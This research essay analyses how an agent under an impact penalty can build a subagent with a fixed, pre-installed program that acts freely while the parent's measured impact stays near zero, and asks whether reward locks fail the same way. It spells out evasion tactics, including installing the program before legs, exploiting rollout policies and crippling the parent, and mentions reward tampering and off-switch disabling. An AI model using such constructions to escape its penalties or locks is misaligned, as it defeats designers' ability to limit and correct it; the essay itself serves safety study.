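# Subagent attacks on impact penalties as a model for getting around locked rewards

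## Impact penalties, reward locks and subagents

An impact penalty lowers an artificial agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world or its own abilities. It limits the damage that a capable agent can do while pursuing a badly specified goal. Stuart Armstrong showed in *Subagents and impact measures*, a 2020 series of online posts, that an agent under some of these penalties (the parent) can build a second agent (the subagent) that acts freely while the parent's measured impact stays low. The parent can do this without tampering with the penalty.

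A reward lock, unlike an impact penalty, stops an agent from editing or disabling some part of its own reward. It matters most for systems that can rewrite much of their own code. Locks and penalties both attach to the reward of one particular agent, so Armstrong's constructions might work against locks too.

### Agents, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings at each time step, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that determines this number. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, where the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the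 agent has observed. A standard agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Most work also discounts later rewards using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward of 1 after n steps counts as γⁿ at the start.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that has to get from one point to another as quickly as possible, with a vase standing in the shortest path. To use invented numbers, suppose the agent is a delivery robot that earns a reward of 1 only on arrival, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The path through the vase takes three steps, so arrival is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. One time in ten, the shards jam the wheels and the robot never arrives, which lowers the expected value to about 0.66.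 The path around the vase takes five steps and always succeeds, so its value is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The best policy is therefore to drive through the vase, which nobody wanted but the reward function doesn't penalize.

### Primary reward minus impact

One remedy is to mention the vase. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, doubt that this goes far enough for powerful systems. An AI told to filter spam could shut down the internet, and an AI told to make paperclips could take over the Earth's resources to make more. Designers can add clauses against killing people, then imprisoning them, then making them unhappy, but the list has to grow with the system's power. Armstrong and Levinstein propose leaving the goal crude and limiting how much the system changes the world. An AI that makes a few more paperclips and otherwise disturbs nothing is safe, even though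 "make paperclips" is a terrible goal.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give a more modest reason for an impact penalty, which is that it keeps mistakes small enough to repair. They treat design as a repeated game in which people write a reward function, watch what the agent does with it and then correct it. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, its designers can fix the reward and try again with little harm done, but fixing the reward won't undo the damage if the robot wrecks expensive equipment.

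Armstrong and Levinstein write the general form as

U = u − μR

where u is the goal, R is the measured impact and μ is a weight. In the vocabulary of later work, u is the primary reward, the reward for the task itself. They want u to have an upper bound that the agent can come close to without much difficulty, and R to have none. Otherwise the agent might accept an enormous penalty in exchange for a still larger gain.

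In the delivery example, suppose breaking the vase counts as one unit of impact, and the penalty applies once, at the second step, with a weight of 0.2. The discounted penalty is 0.2 × 0.81, or about 0.16. This lowers the value of the path through the vase to about 0.49, so the robot goes around. Any weight above roughly 0.08 has the same effect. A flat ban on irreversible change would also save the vase, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent under such a ban could never make an omelette, however much its owner wanted one. With a penalty, a large enough primary reward can still outweigh the impact of breaking the eggs.

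Choosing the weight is harder in practice than it looks from this arithmetic. In the small grid worlds Turner and colleagues used for their tests, an agent with too high a weight never finished its task. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a very high weight and lowering it until the AI does something useful, but they warn that a single step down from a weight at which the AI does nothing may already make it dangerous.

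Measuring impact also requires a baseline, a reference case for comparison. Using the starting state as the baseline gives the agent bad incentives when the world changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. An agent penalized for every irreversible departure from the starting state takes the dish off the belt, so that nobody eats it. An inaction baseline, the world as it would have been had the agent never acted, removes that incentive but creates another. An agent rewarded for lifting a vase off a belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken had the agent done nothing. Turner and colleagues therefore use a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that one step and penalizes each change only once.

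Proposals differ on what R measures. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest, among other options, tracking billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Turner and colleagues instead measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn a set of auxiliary rewards, which are reward functions that nobody asks it to pursue. Five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to produce careful behaviour in their grid worlds.

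### Locking part of a reward

An impact penalty can't constrain an agent that can delete it. Everitt and colleagues observe that an implemented reward function is typically a computer program running on a nearby machine, and that an agent that maximizes the reward it receives may have an incentive to rewrite that program. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) identifies a current version of this problem in training methods where language models grade their own work, which gives them potential control over the signal that trains them.

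Here, a reward lock is any protection that stops an agent from editing or disabling some part of its own reward, and the protected part is the locked term. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) provides the formal tools for stating this. It separates two kinds of self-modification. An agent may choose the policy it will follow at the next step, or it may choose its next utility function, the rule by which it scores what happens. If the only utility function available is the one it already has, the agent cannot change its goal, and the model reduces to an ordinary agent. A reward lock extends these definitions slightly. The reward is the sum of a locked term L and an open remainder E, which the agent can replace with anything it likes. Every reward function it can reach therefore has the form L + E′, with the same L in each.

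Their chess example shows that a lock protects only the part of the reward it covers. An agent plays through a text interface and earns reward for making legal moves and for winning. It finds a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move, and the command sets its utility function to return 1 forever. If a lock covered the reward for legal moves, the same command could still wipe out the reward for winning, but the agent would keep losing reward for every illegal move.

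Everitt, Filan and colleagues prefer an agent with no incentive to edit its goal to one that is unable to edit it, since they expect highly intelligent systems to find ways to modify themselves. That is a fair objection to relying on locks, but the comparison with impact penalties assumes that the lock never breaks, because the penalties in Armstrong's constructions never break.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, comes close to describing a mind that can edit nearly all of itself except one part of its reward. His Gödel machine is a theoretical program that may rewrite any of its own code, including the code that searches for improvements, once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. In one of his illustrations, two bits of the machine's memory change only through outside input, and total reward rises by 3 whenever that input sets both bits to 1. The machine can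 rewrite everything around those bits but cannot set them itself. It can, however, replace its utility function if the replacement is provably better by the standard of the old one. If rewrites were also barred from altering the rule that turns those two bits into reward, that part of the reward would be fully locked.

Self-editing systems have now been built. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested each rewrite on programming tasks instead of requiring a proof that it was an improvement. Over 80 rounds of editing its own Python code, their system raised its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, from 20% to 50%. Its language model stayed frozen, and the system could not modify the procedure that chose which versions to develop further. That procedure sits outside the agent, so it only loosely resembles a reward lock. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic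 Systems* (2026), a survey, covers several related systems, including an agent that changes its own tools while it works on a task.

The design in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) is closer to a lock. Its agent maximizes a "container" reward function that the builders intend to keep the same for the agent's whole life. At each step the container uses a second function, the "payload", which people can replace through an input terminal. The agent has reason to protect the container, but without further safeguards it also has reason to manipulate people into uploading a payload that gives enormous rewards. It would then get as much reward as tampering could give it, without changing the container.

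### Editing, copying, succeeding and delegating

An agent that can rewrite its own code can usually also write code for other machines, which makes four acts easy to confuse. Suppose the delivery robot has a locked penalty for breaking things.

The robot *edits itself* when it rewrites its route planner. There is still only one robot, and the penalty still applies to it. It *copies itself* when it loads its code into a second body; the copy has the same reward if the locked term is copied too. It *builds a successor* when it designs a better robot, hands over the job and stops acting. It *builds a subagent* when it designs another robot and sends it down the corridor, but stays where it is, still running and collecting its own reward.

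Turner and colleagues count a loss of ability as impact, just as they count a gain, so a parent that switched itself off after handing over the job could incur a large impact penalty, while one that stayed in place with its abilities unchanged may incur none.

Real cases do not always fit one category, and "subagent" itself is hard to define. Zhang and colleagues describe their system as self-modifying, but each chosen agent produces a new, altered version and stays in an archive for use in later rounds, which is closer to making an altered copy than to editing in place. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on, groups successors, self-improvement and the making of powerful tools under one problem, called robust delegation. The initial agent has all the power in the sense that it decides exactly what to build, but the thing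 it builds may be far more intelligent. The survey also warns that an agent may create subagents by accident when it searches a space of possible programs rich enough to contain them.

Agents now routinely delegate tasks to subagents and wait while the subagents work. The programmer Simon Willison describes a coding agent that starts a subagent to explore a body of code, pauses while it works, and then uses its findings to make the edits. Such an agent already has the means to hand work to another, although this arrangement is not an attempt to get around a safeguard.

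### From impact measures to subagents

Armstrong wrote a note on subagents in 2015. In a paper dated the same year that appeared online in 2017, he and Levinstein asked what would happen if an AI rewrote the module that estimates its own impact. They suggested that an AI committed to low impact would make its future copies at least as committed, but admitted that this argument "does not feel fully reassuring". They also noted that several low-impact AIs might together have a large impact. Krakovna and colleagues then separated the choice of baseline from the choice of what to measure, and Turner and colleagues measured impact on the agent's own abilities, in a method they named attainable utility preservation. In 2020, Armstrong published posts criticizing these newer measures. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) nevertheless extends attainable utility preservation by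 adjusting the weight of the penalty during operation, with statistical guarantees on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

In Armstrong's constructions, the parent keeps its penalty and computes it as the designers specified. The subagent does the things the designers hoped to discourage, but the parent's penalty hardly changes. A reward lock guarantees that the locked term stays in the parent's reward, but the parent in these constructions never tries to change its reward. If a penalty can remain intact and still fail to prevent what it was meant to discourage, can a reward that the agent cannot edit fail in the same way?

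## How a subagent keeps the measured impact low

The answer turns on what exactly an impact penalty measures. Turner and colleagues define the attainable utility penalty for taking action a in state s as

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_R |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅)|

The sum runs over the auxiliary rewards R, and ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step. Q_R(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could expect from R if it took action a now and then did whatever earns the most R. Q_R(s, ∅) is the same value if the agent does nothing first. Both are attainable utilities, meaning what the agent could get if it switched to pursuing R, even if it never does.

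The vertical bars make the penalty count a gain in ability as much as an equal loss. Turner and colleagues penalize gains to cover agents that try to avoid shutdown. An agent that hides in the factory to avoid correction keeps abilities that shutdown would have ended, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding.

At each step the agent receives

R₀(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

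where R₀ is the primary reward and λ is the weight. SCALE(s) is the sum of Q_R(s, ∅) over all the auxiliary rewards, so the penalty is a fraction of the total ability the agent would have after doing nothing. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten therefore changes nothing. The scale also explains why agents with too high a weight never finished their task in the grid worlds. Reaching the goal ended the episode and cut every attainable utility to zero, so the fraction was 1 and success paid 1 − λ, which is negative for any weight above 1. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* still uses the same sum and the same scale in 2026. Armstrong leaves the scale out and mostly works with a single auxiliary reward. That simplifies the arithmetic, and a penalty of zero stays zero whatever one divides it by.

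### The two baselines

The inaction baseline at step t is the state the agent would be in if it had taken ∅ at every step since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state it would be in if it had replaced only its latest action with ∅. The formula above uses the stepwise baseline, since both of its terms start from the agent's actual state. To use the inaction baseline instead, we define V_R(s) as the most R the agent could expect from state s onwards, and compare V_R in the actual state with V_R in the baseline state.

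"Doing nothing" needs a definition too. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step, while Armstrong and Levinstein imagined a world in which nobody had ever switched the AI on. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that these differ slightly, because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings, as when people walk around a parked robot.

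For subagents, the important difference between the baselines arises when the parent really does nothing. Under the stepwise baseline, the two terms are then identical and the penalty is exactly zero, whatever else is happening in the world. Turner and colleagues wanted this property so that an idle agent would never be penalized. Under the inaction baseline, an agent that changed its abilities at step 5 is penalized again at each later step for as long as the difference lasts, even if it does nothing.

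### The corridor of teleporters

Armstrong works through the stepwise case in the *Appendix* to his 2020 series. A robot stands in a very long corridor with a blue button at the far end, and it gets a primary reward of 1 if the button is pressed. Every three squares, the top wall has an alcove with a glowing square, set back alternately by one or two squares. A robot that reaches a glowing square can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

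The designers want to prevent that, so they choose an auxiliary reward R that gives a large amount, Ω, if the robot ever stands on a certain red button. No path leads to the red button, so the robot can get there only by teleporting. If the nearest glowing square is k moves away, the most the robot could get from R is Ωγᵏ⁺¹.

The robot starts two moves from a teleporter. Suppose, for illustration, that Ω is 100, the discount factor is 0.9 and the weight is 1. The robot's attainable utility is then 100 × 0.9³, or 72.9. One step closer to the teleporter it would be 81, a change that brings a penalty of 8.1. One step further away it would be 65.6, for a penalty of 7.3. The reward for the blue button is at most 1, so neither step is worth taking. The robot can still get down the corridor, because the alternating alcoves allow a zigzag path on which it is always two moves from some teleporter.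 So far the penalty has worked as intended, since the robot does its job and never learns to teleport.

Now suppose that the parts for a second robot lie within reach. The parent assembles it in the next square. Throughout the work the parent stays two moves from a teleporter, and its quickest way to the red button is still to go there itself. Its attainable utility is therefore the same whether it spends a turn building or waiting, and building costs nothing. Once the subagent is running, the parent does nothing forever, so its penalty at every later step is

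|Q_R(s, ∅) − Q_R(s, ∅)| = 0

The subagent walks to the teleporter, acquires the power the designers were worried about, and teleports to the blue button. The parent gets the reward because R₀ gives it when any robot is on the button. A reader asked about this assumption, and Armstrong replied that if the parent itself had to be on the button, the subagent could suitably cripple the parent and then carry it there.

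The subagent needs three turns, two to reach the teleporter and one to use it. Building it is therefore worthwhile when walking would take over three turns longer than building. If the zigzag walk takes 30 turns and building takes 10, the parent's discounted reward is 0.9³⁰ (about 0.04) if it walks and 0.9¹³ (about 0.25) if it builds the subagent.

The parent's attainable utility may change greatly once the subagent starts to move. For example, a subagent that can teleport might be able to carry the parent to the red button. But the same subagent appears on both sides of the subtraction, so any such change cancels. In *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures* (2020), Armstrong extends this to every impact measure that compares the current state with a stepwise baseline state. If the latest action was ∅, the two states are identical, so the distance between them is zero. He limits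 the claim to worlds without chance events, since two random outcomes can differ by luck. The cancellation is exact under Turner and colleagues' formula even in a random world, because Q_R is already an average over outcomes.

### The red and blue buttons

Under an inaction baseline, the parent cannot remove its penalty by standing still. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) uses a smaller grid to show how a subagent helps in this case. A robot moves one square per turn and can handle objects in the eight squares around it, which contain the parts of a second robot. The primary reward is 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button in the east. The single auxiliary reward R is 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. A one-way door just west of the blue button lets robots move east but not back.

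The robot starts eight moves from the red button, so V_R is γ⁸, or about 0.43 with a discount factor of 0.9. Nothing in this world changes by itself, so the baseline value remains γ⁸ for the whole episode. Armstrong first charges only for increases in ability, which makes the penalty at distance d from the red button

max(0, γᵈ − γ⁸)

on every turn, multiplied by the weight. The robot can go anywhere for free as long as it stays at least eight moves from the red button.

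Two corridors lead to the blue button. The short one takes nine turns but passes next to the red button. The long one stays at a safe distance from it and takes 28 turns. A robot one move from the red button has a V_R of 0.9, so a single turn there incurs a penalty of 0.47 times the weight. If the weight is high, the parent takes the long corridor and earns γ²⁸, about 0.05.

A subagent can go down the short corridor for a reward of γ⁹, about 0.39, ignoring the time it takes to build the subagent. The parent gains whenever building takes fewer than 19 turns. If it takes ten, the reward is γ¹⁹, about 0.14, which is still more than twice the reward for taking the long corridor.

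The subagent can use a corridor that is closed to the parent because of how V_R is defined. When the subagent is one move from the red button, it could press the button on the next turn. But V_R is the amount of R that would follow if the *parent* switched to pursuing R, and the parent is still at its starting point, eight moves away. The subagent has a fixed program and will walk past the button whatever the parent decides, so V_R is still γ⁸ and the penalty is zero. Penalizing losses of ability as well would make no difference in this layout, because the parent's distance from the red button has not changed.

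The subagent must run a fixed program. If it obeyed when the parent shouted "go south!", shouting would be the parent's best way to earn R. V_R would jump to γ, and the parent would incur the same penalty as if it were standing there itself, so an obedient subagent would have to take the long corridor. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of proposals for low-impact AI, attach the same condition to Armstrong's result: the parent must not control the subagent once it begins to act, since the subagent's actions would then count as the parent's own. The parent therefore gives up some control to keep its penalty low.

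Armstrong then removes the one-way door. The last stretch of the long corridor now lies within eight moves of the red button, so the parent incurs a penalty on either route. It can get the blue button pressed without a penalty only by staying put and sending a subagent, so it might do this even if building the subagent were slow or carried a small penalty of its own.

The subagent is still constrained, however. Suppose the red button sits in the middle of the short corridor, so that any robot passing through has to step on it. Once a subagent sets off down that corridor, the parent's best way to earn R is to wait. As the subagent approaches the button, V_R climbs towards 1 and the penalty towards 1 − γ⁸, or about 0.57 per turn. The subagent therefore has to take the long way round, though even that can be a route the parent could not take without incurring a penalty.

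Another variation shows how weak this restriction is. In it, a robot triggers the auxiliary reward only by staying on the red button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can walk down the short corridor, pause on the button for one extra turn and leave without triggering the reward. The parent could not do this itself, even though its movements would be the same. Its V_R rises as it nears the button, because a parent that switched to pursuing R would choose an odd number of turns. So the parent must avoid being *able* to raise R, while the subagent only has to avoid actually raising it. Armstrong compares the weaker restriction to his older idea of tracking billions of facts about the world, which limits what happens and not what could happen.

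### Programming the subagent to react to the parent

In both worlds the parent could easily build the subagent without a penalty, because its own route to the red button remained as good as any other. In general, a second robot would help its builder with almost anything, including the auxiliary rewards, which would raise Q_R and trigger the penalty. Armstrong's general argument shows how the parent can cancel that help in advance. For simplicity, he assumes that the parent can build the subagent in a single action, which I'll call b (for "build").

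The parent gives the subagent this rule for its first turn: if the parent has started to pursue R as well as it can, dismantle yourself; otherwise, act freely. Q_R(s, b) is by definition what the parent would earn if it built the subagent and then did its best for R. In that case the subagent would take itself apart, leaving the parent where it would have been had it done nothing. So

Q_R(s, b) = Q_R(s, ∅)

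and the penalty for building is zero. The same rule covers a long list of auxiliary rewards, because the subagent reacts to whichever one the parent pursues and never has to deal with two at once. In reality the parent pursues none of them. It does nothing, the subagent sees this and goes to work on R₀, and under the stepwise baseline the parent never pays again.

Armstrong's argument also requires that the subagent's free behaviour produce no more of any auxiliary reward than the parent could have earned by doing nothing for a step and then pursuing that reward. Suppose the parent could earn 0.73 from R without a subagent, but a subagent left to act freely would happen to produce 0.90. The parent's best policy for R would then be to leave the subagent running, so Q_R would rise to 0.90 and building the subagent would incur a penalty of 0.17. Armstrong thinks behaviour that meets this condition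 very likely exists, since few activities produce as much R as trying to maximise R. It is harder to find behaviour that also earns a lot of R₀.

Dismantling itself is the simplest way for the subagent to keep Q_R constant, but it could also stay intact and help or hinder the parent by the right amount. If its most helpful behaviour would let the parent earn 0.90 and its most obstructive would hold the parent to 0.50, some random mixture of the two gives exactly 0.73. Armstrong uses this version for the inaction baseline, where the target is what the parent could have earned after a whole episode of inaction, because dismantling the subagent may not restore that value. If the subagent can't hit the target for every auxiliary reward, it only needs to bring the average penalty below that of the parent's other options. Ordinary actions rarely have such precise effects on so many attainable utilities,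 so Armstrong concludes that an agent might build a subagent just to minimize its penalty.

A reader of *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* objected that the subagent's way of knowing what the parent is pursuing seemed circular, because the subagent's behaviour depends on which action is best for R, which in turn depends on the subagent's behaviour. Armstrong answered that the parent wrote the program and can predict its effects, and that it could even let the subagent read its mind. In his simplest answer, which requires neither prediction nor mind reading, the parent programs the subagent to get out of the way if the parent starts moving. A parent pursuing R would then head for the red button, so a parent that stands still is not pursuing R. The subagent needs no concept of R. In the button world with a stepwise baseline, Armstrong uses an even cruder program: do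 nothing for two turns, then do anything.

In the discussion below the *Appendix*, Armstrong also suggests a version without special rules, in which the subagent gets the parent's own reward, R₀ minus the penalty, and the penalty still refers to the parent. The subagent then has a reason to keep the parent's measured ability steady, by strengthening or weakening the parent as necessary, while nothing directly limits the subagent's own power. Flo, who had summarized the argument for the *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted that the subagent would be as free as Armstrong supposed, because building something that will weaken the parent should itself carry a large penalty unless the damage is reversible. This objection has some force if the subagent cripples its parent, but much less if it leaves the parent alone.

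### Why the program comes before the legs

Building a subagent in practice takes many actions, and the parent is penalized for each one that changes its attainable utilities, so the order of the steps matters. Suppose the parent is eight moves from the red button and finishes building a robot that moves twice as fast as itself before programming it. With the robot beside it, the parent could spend one turn programming it to press the red button and wait four turns for it to arrive. The parent's attainable utility would rise from 0.43 to γ⁵, about 0.59. It would incur a penalty of 0.16 just for having the robot, even if it planned to give the robot a harmless program.

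Armstrong's parent avoids this by assembling the robot subagent without legs, installing its program and attaching the legs last. Without legs, the robot can't reach either button, so it adds nothing to what the parent could do. By the time the robot can walk, its program already determines how it will respond if the parent pursues R.

The parent also has to make the program hard to change. If it could rewrite the program after attaching the legs, it could use the robot to earn R, and Q_R would go up just as if the robot had no program. Building the robot can also lower the parent's attainable utility, since the parts may have been useful for something else or the half-built robot may block the parent's path. Armstrong notes that the subagent would have to compensate for such losses to keep the parent's attainable utility constant.

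### Looking more than one step ahead

A comparison over a single step misses delayed effects, with or without subagents. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step on which the agent is running. Disabling the switch at the first step should carry a large penalty, since it secures the agent's whole future, which is worth 250 with their discount factor of 0.996. But an agent that did nothing at the first step could still disable the switch at the second, so the attainable utilities after disabling the switch and after doing nothing differ by only 1.

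The usual remedy is a rollout, a simulation of what would happen if the agent took each of the two options and then did nothing for several more steps. In the off-switch example, one simulated agent is still running at the end and the other has shut down, so the comparison produces a large penalty. Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues instead combine all later steps into a rollout value,

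RV_R(s) = (1 − γ) × (V_R(s₀) + γV_R(s₁) + γ²V_R(s₂) + …)

where s₀ is the state s itself and sₖ is the state after k further steps of inaction. The factor 1 − γ turns the discounted sum into a weighted average.

Rollouts catch the simplest subagents, such as a program that waits two turns and then acts freely. It no longer escapes the penalty if the rollout runs past those two turns and the subagent's actions change how much reward the parent could get. In the comments on *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures*, Krakovna argued that this limits the whole subagent problem. She observed that in the teleporter corridor, the auxiliary reward counts only the parent's own visit to the red button, and the subagent never goes there. Designers could choose auxiliary rewards that a subagent is bound to trigger, such as a reward for being in any state other than the one before the subagent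 existed.

Armstrong objected that this would require a general way of recognizing subagents, which he regards as probably impossible. Krakovna replied that the designers need only recognize the starting state, and she seems to be right about that. Armstrong's other objection is stronger. An agent can still benefit from a subagent that incurs some penalty, as long as the penalty is smaller than for other ways of getting the same thing done, and an auxiliary reward for any departure from the starting state would also increase the penalty on ordinary useful actions.

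Armstrong accepted that inaction rollouts change the result. After building the subagent, the parent does nothing. The simulation of the actual world therefore contains a working subagent and an idle parent, while the comparison contains only an idle parent. This matches the comparison under an inaction baseline that starts when the parent builds the subagent. The subagent faces the same weak restriction as in the button world. It may not press the red button, but it may still learn to teleport.

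The subagent can escape even this restriction if the designers simulate one policy and the parent follows another. Suppose that in the simulated rollouts the parent follows some policy π₀ other than doing nothing. The parent programs the subagent to preserve the parent's ability to earn R while the parent follows π₀, and to act freely once the parent deviates from it. The parent's ability then stays level in the rollouts, so there is no penalty. But the parent actually does nothing, which frees the subagent at the first step where π₀ calls for an action.

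Armstrong at first thought this trick would also work when π₀ was inaction, with the parent making a harmless movement to signal that it had left the simulated policy. A reader called Gurkenglas found a flaw in this, and Armstrong corrected the post. If the parent spins on the spot, the rollout after the spin contains a subagent acting freely, while the rollout after waiting does not, so the parent is penalized for the spin. The practical lesson is to use inaction for both the comparison step and the rollouts.

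Rollouts can also give an agent a new reason to delegate. Lindner and colleagues stress that doing nothing is not always safe, using the example of an agent driving on a highway. On a winding road, a simulation of inaction ends in a crash, so each small turn of the wheel looks like a drastic change and the agent is penalized again at every bend. Krakovna noted that an agent in this position could benefit from building a subagent, because doing so effectively replaces the stepwise baseline with an inaction baseline for the rest of the episode.

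### An existence proof and a conjecture

Armstrong's two worlds and his general argument show that a subagent of this kind can exist. The parent can build it without incurring a stepwise penalty if the subagent can observe the parent's policy, the parent can fix the subagent's program in advance, and the subagent's free behaviour doesn't produce too much of any auxiliary reward. But the general argument assumes that the parent can build the subagent in one action. It doesn't show whether a capable agent could usually complete a real construction project without incurring a large penalty at any step, which Armstrong identifies as the part of his case most open to criticism.

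His reasons for expecting that it could are informal. Nobody has proved it impossible, and he found programs that work in simple cases despite being only human. A highly capable agent would have many more actions to choose from, and an intelligent subagent could satisfy several constraints at once in a way that a passive tool could not. The penalty also doesn't have to be zero, because almost any useful action will have some measured impact.

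There are also reasons to doubt that an agent could build a subagent without incurring a large penalty. Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary rewards by default, and each step of the construction would have to keep the total change across all of them small. Flo argued that in a world where agents can build other agents, much of the parent's attainable utility may come from being able to build a specialized helper for each auxiliary reward. If specialized helpers are easier to make than a general one, using up time and materials on a general one could lower every attainable utility at once, and the penalty would rule it out.

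Experiments with the penalty don't settle whether agents would use subagents to get around it, because the agents tested had little chance to delegate. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent could only move in four directions or do nothing. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the penalty in SafeLife, a much larger game in which agents can also create and destroy living cells. The penalty worked well on one task, where an agent with a single auxiliary reward earned 98% as much as an agent without a penalty and caused just over half the side effects. But the game did not give the agent the parts to build a second robot.

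Turner, commenting on the *Appendix*, asked Armstrong to state explicitly that his construction enlarges the parent's set of actions, because the parent must be able to make requests of the subagent and install programs that depend on earlier events. Turner accepted this assumption as legitimate. He also agreed that an agent could make the formal measure of its power differ from its actual power, and called this the main open problem in measuring impact.

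## What the construction depends on

How much a parent's measured power can differ from its real power depends on what the penalty measures and on the baseline. The penalty in both of Armstrong's worlds is indexical, meaning that it refers to one particular agent, so the abilities of other agents do not count.

### Three ways to measure impact

Armstrong and Levinstein call their proposal to track billions of facts "twenty billion questions". Let v stand for one complete set of answers to all the questions, X for the event that the AI gets switched on, and ¬X for the event that it doesn't. (They imagine a start-up signal that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it.) The impact is then

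R = max_v |P(v | X) − P(v | ¬X)|

or the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any set of answers. To take a single invented question, suppose the Shanghai stock exchange has a 30% chance of closing above some level without the AI and a 45% chance with it. The impact is 0.15, whether the AI bought the shares or a robot it had built did so. The formula doesn't mention anyone's abilities, so the measure is non-indexical.

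The questions must not be too closely tied to whether the AI is running. The AI's own electricity consumption would be a bad choice, but the whole county's would do if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. Armstrong and Levinstein also concede that an AI in control of the world could set every answer to whatever value it liked. They intend the questions to catch the AI before it starts making sweeping changes.

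Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, counts the situations an agent can no longer get to. The reachability of state y from state x, written Reach(x, y), is γⁿ if the agent's quickest route takes n steps, and 0 if there is no route. The penalty in state s, compared with a baseline state s′, is

(1/|S|) × Σ_y max(Reach(s′, y) − Reach(s, y), 0)

where |S| is the number of states. One of their test worlds contains a box that the agent has to push out of its way, either down into a corner, where it stays for good, or to the right. Suppose there are 100 states and distance doesn't matter (γ = 1). If the corner rules out 20 states and the push to the right rules out 5, the penalties are 0.2 and 0.05. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, gives the maximum penalty of 1 for both. Even after pushing the box back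 from the right, the agent ends up standing on the wrong side of it.

Relative reachability is indexical, because it depends on the routes open to this agent. It also ignores gains, since the maximum with 0 removes every state that has become easier to reach. Attainable utility is indexical too, but it counts gains and losses alike. Krakovna and colleagues write both measures in one general form:

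Σ_x w_x × f(V_x(s′) − V_x(s))

Here x ranges over goals, which may be states to reach or auxiliary rewards to earn. V_x is how well the agent could achieve goal x, w_x is a weight, and f determines which differences incur a penalty. Relative reachability uses f(d) = max(d, 0), and attainable utility uses f(d) = |d|. Designers could swap these functions, so that relative reachability also penalizes gains and attainable utility penalizes only losses. For subagents, the choice of f matters more than the choice of goals.

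### Baseline and measure

Armstrong first asked, for each measure, whether a parent could build a subagent without a penalty and whether it would benefit from doing so. In his first answer, only relative reachability depended on the baseline. Victoria Krakovna commented that he had conflated the effects of the baseline with those of the measure, and that separating them would help. She suspected that twenty billion questions would have the same problem under a stepwise baseline, and expected attainable utility to avoid it under an inaction baseline.

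Armstrong credited her with the point in *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures* and showed that her suspicion about twenty billion questions was correct, but her expectation about attainable utility was only partly right. His revised results were as follows.

| Measure | Can the parent build a subagent without a penalty? | Does the subagent neutralize a stepwise penalty? | Does it neutralize an inaction penalty? |
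|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions (non-indexical) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability (indexical, penalizes losses) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility (indexical, penalizes gains and losses) | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

Under the stepwise baseline, every impact measure fails once the parent stops acting, whether or not it is indexical, because the two worlds being compared are then identical. The air pressure in Dhaka, for example, is the same in both, however much a subagent has changed it.

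That column assumes a penalty without rollouts. The last column applies to penalties with inaction rollouts. Krakovna and colleagues recommend rollouts, and the planning agents that Turner and colleagues tested simulate inaction up to the ninth time step. So the last column is the better guide to the penalties designers would use.

Twenty billion questions holds up against subagents because its baseline, a world where nobody switched the AI on, doesn't change when the parent does nothing, and because it counts the subagent's changes in full. Armstrong allows one exception, in which a parent might build a subagent somewhere so remote that none of the questions covers it. But the parent would have the same reason to go there itself, so the subagent adds no new problem.

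### Why losses stay covered and gains do not

The other two results in the last column follow from a short argument of Armstrong's. Suppose the subagent's program responds to whatever the parent does, so that if the parent follows policy π, the subagent follows σ(π). Let v be the amount of some auxiliary reward R that a pair of policies would produce. The parent's attainable utility is

V_parent = max_π v(π, σ(π))

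because the parent can choose only its own policy and has to take the subagent's response as given. If parent and subagent both set out to earn R, they could get

V_pair = max_π,π′ v(π, π′)

V_pair can never be smaller than V_parent, since the parent and subagent could always choose the policies that the program would have produced anyway. The designers would like to penalize changes in V_pair, but they would first have to specify what a subagent is, so they have to penalize changes in V_parent instead.

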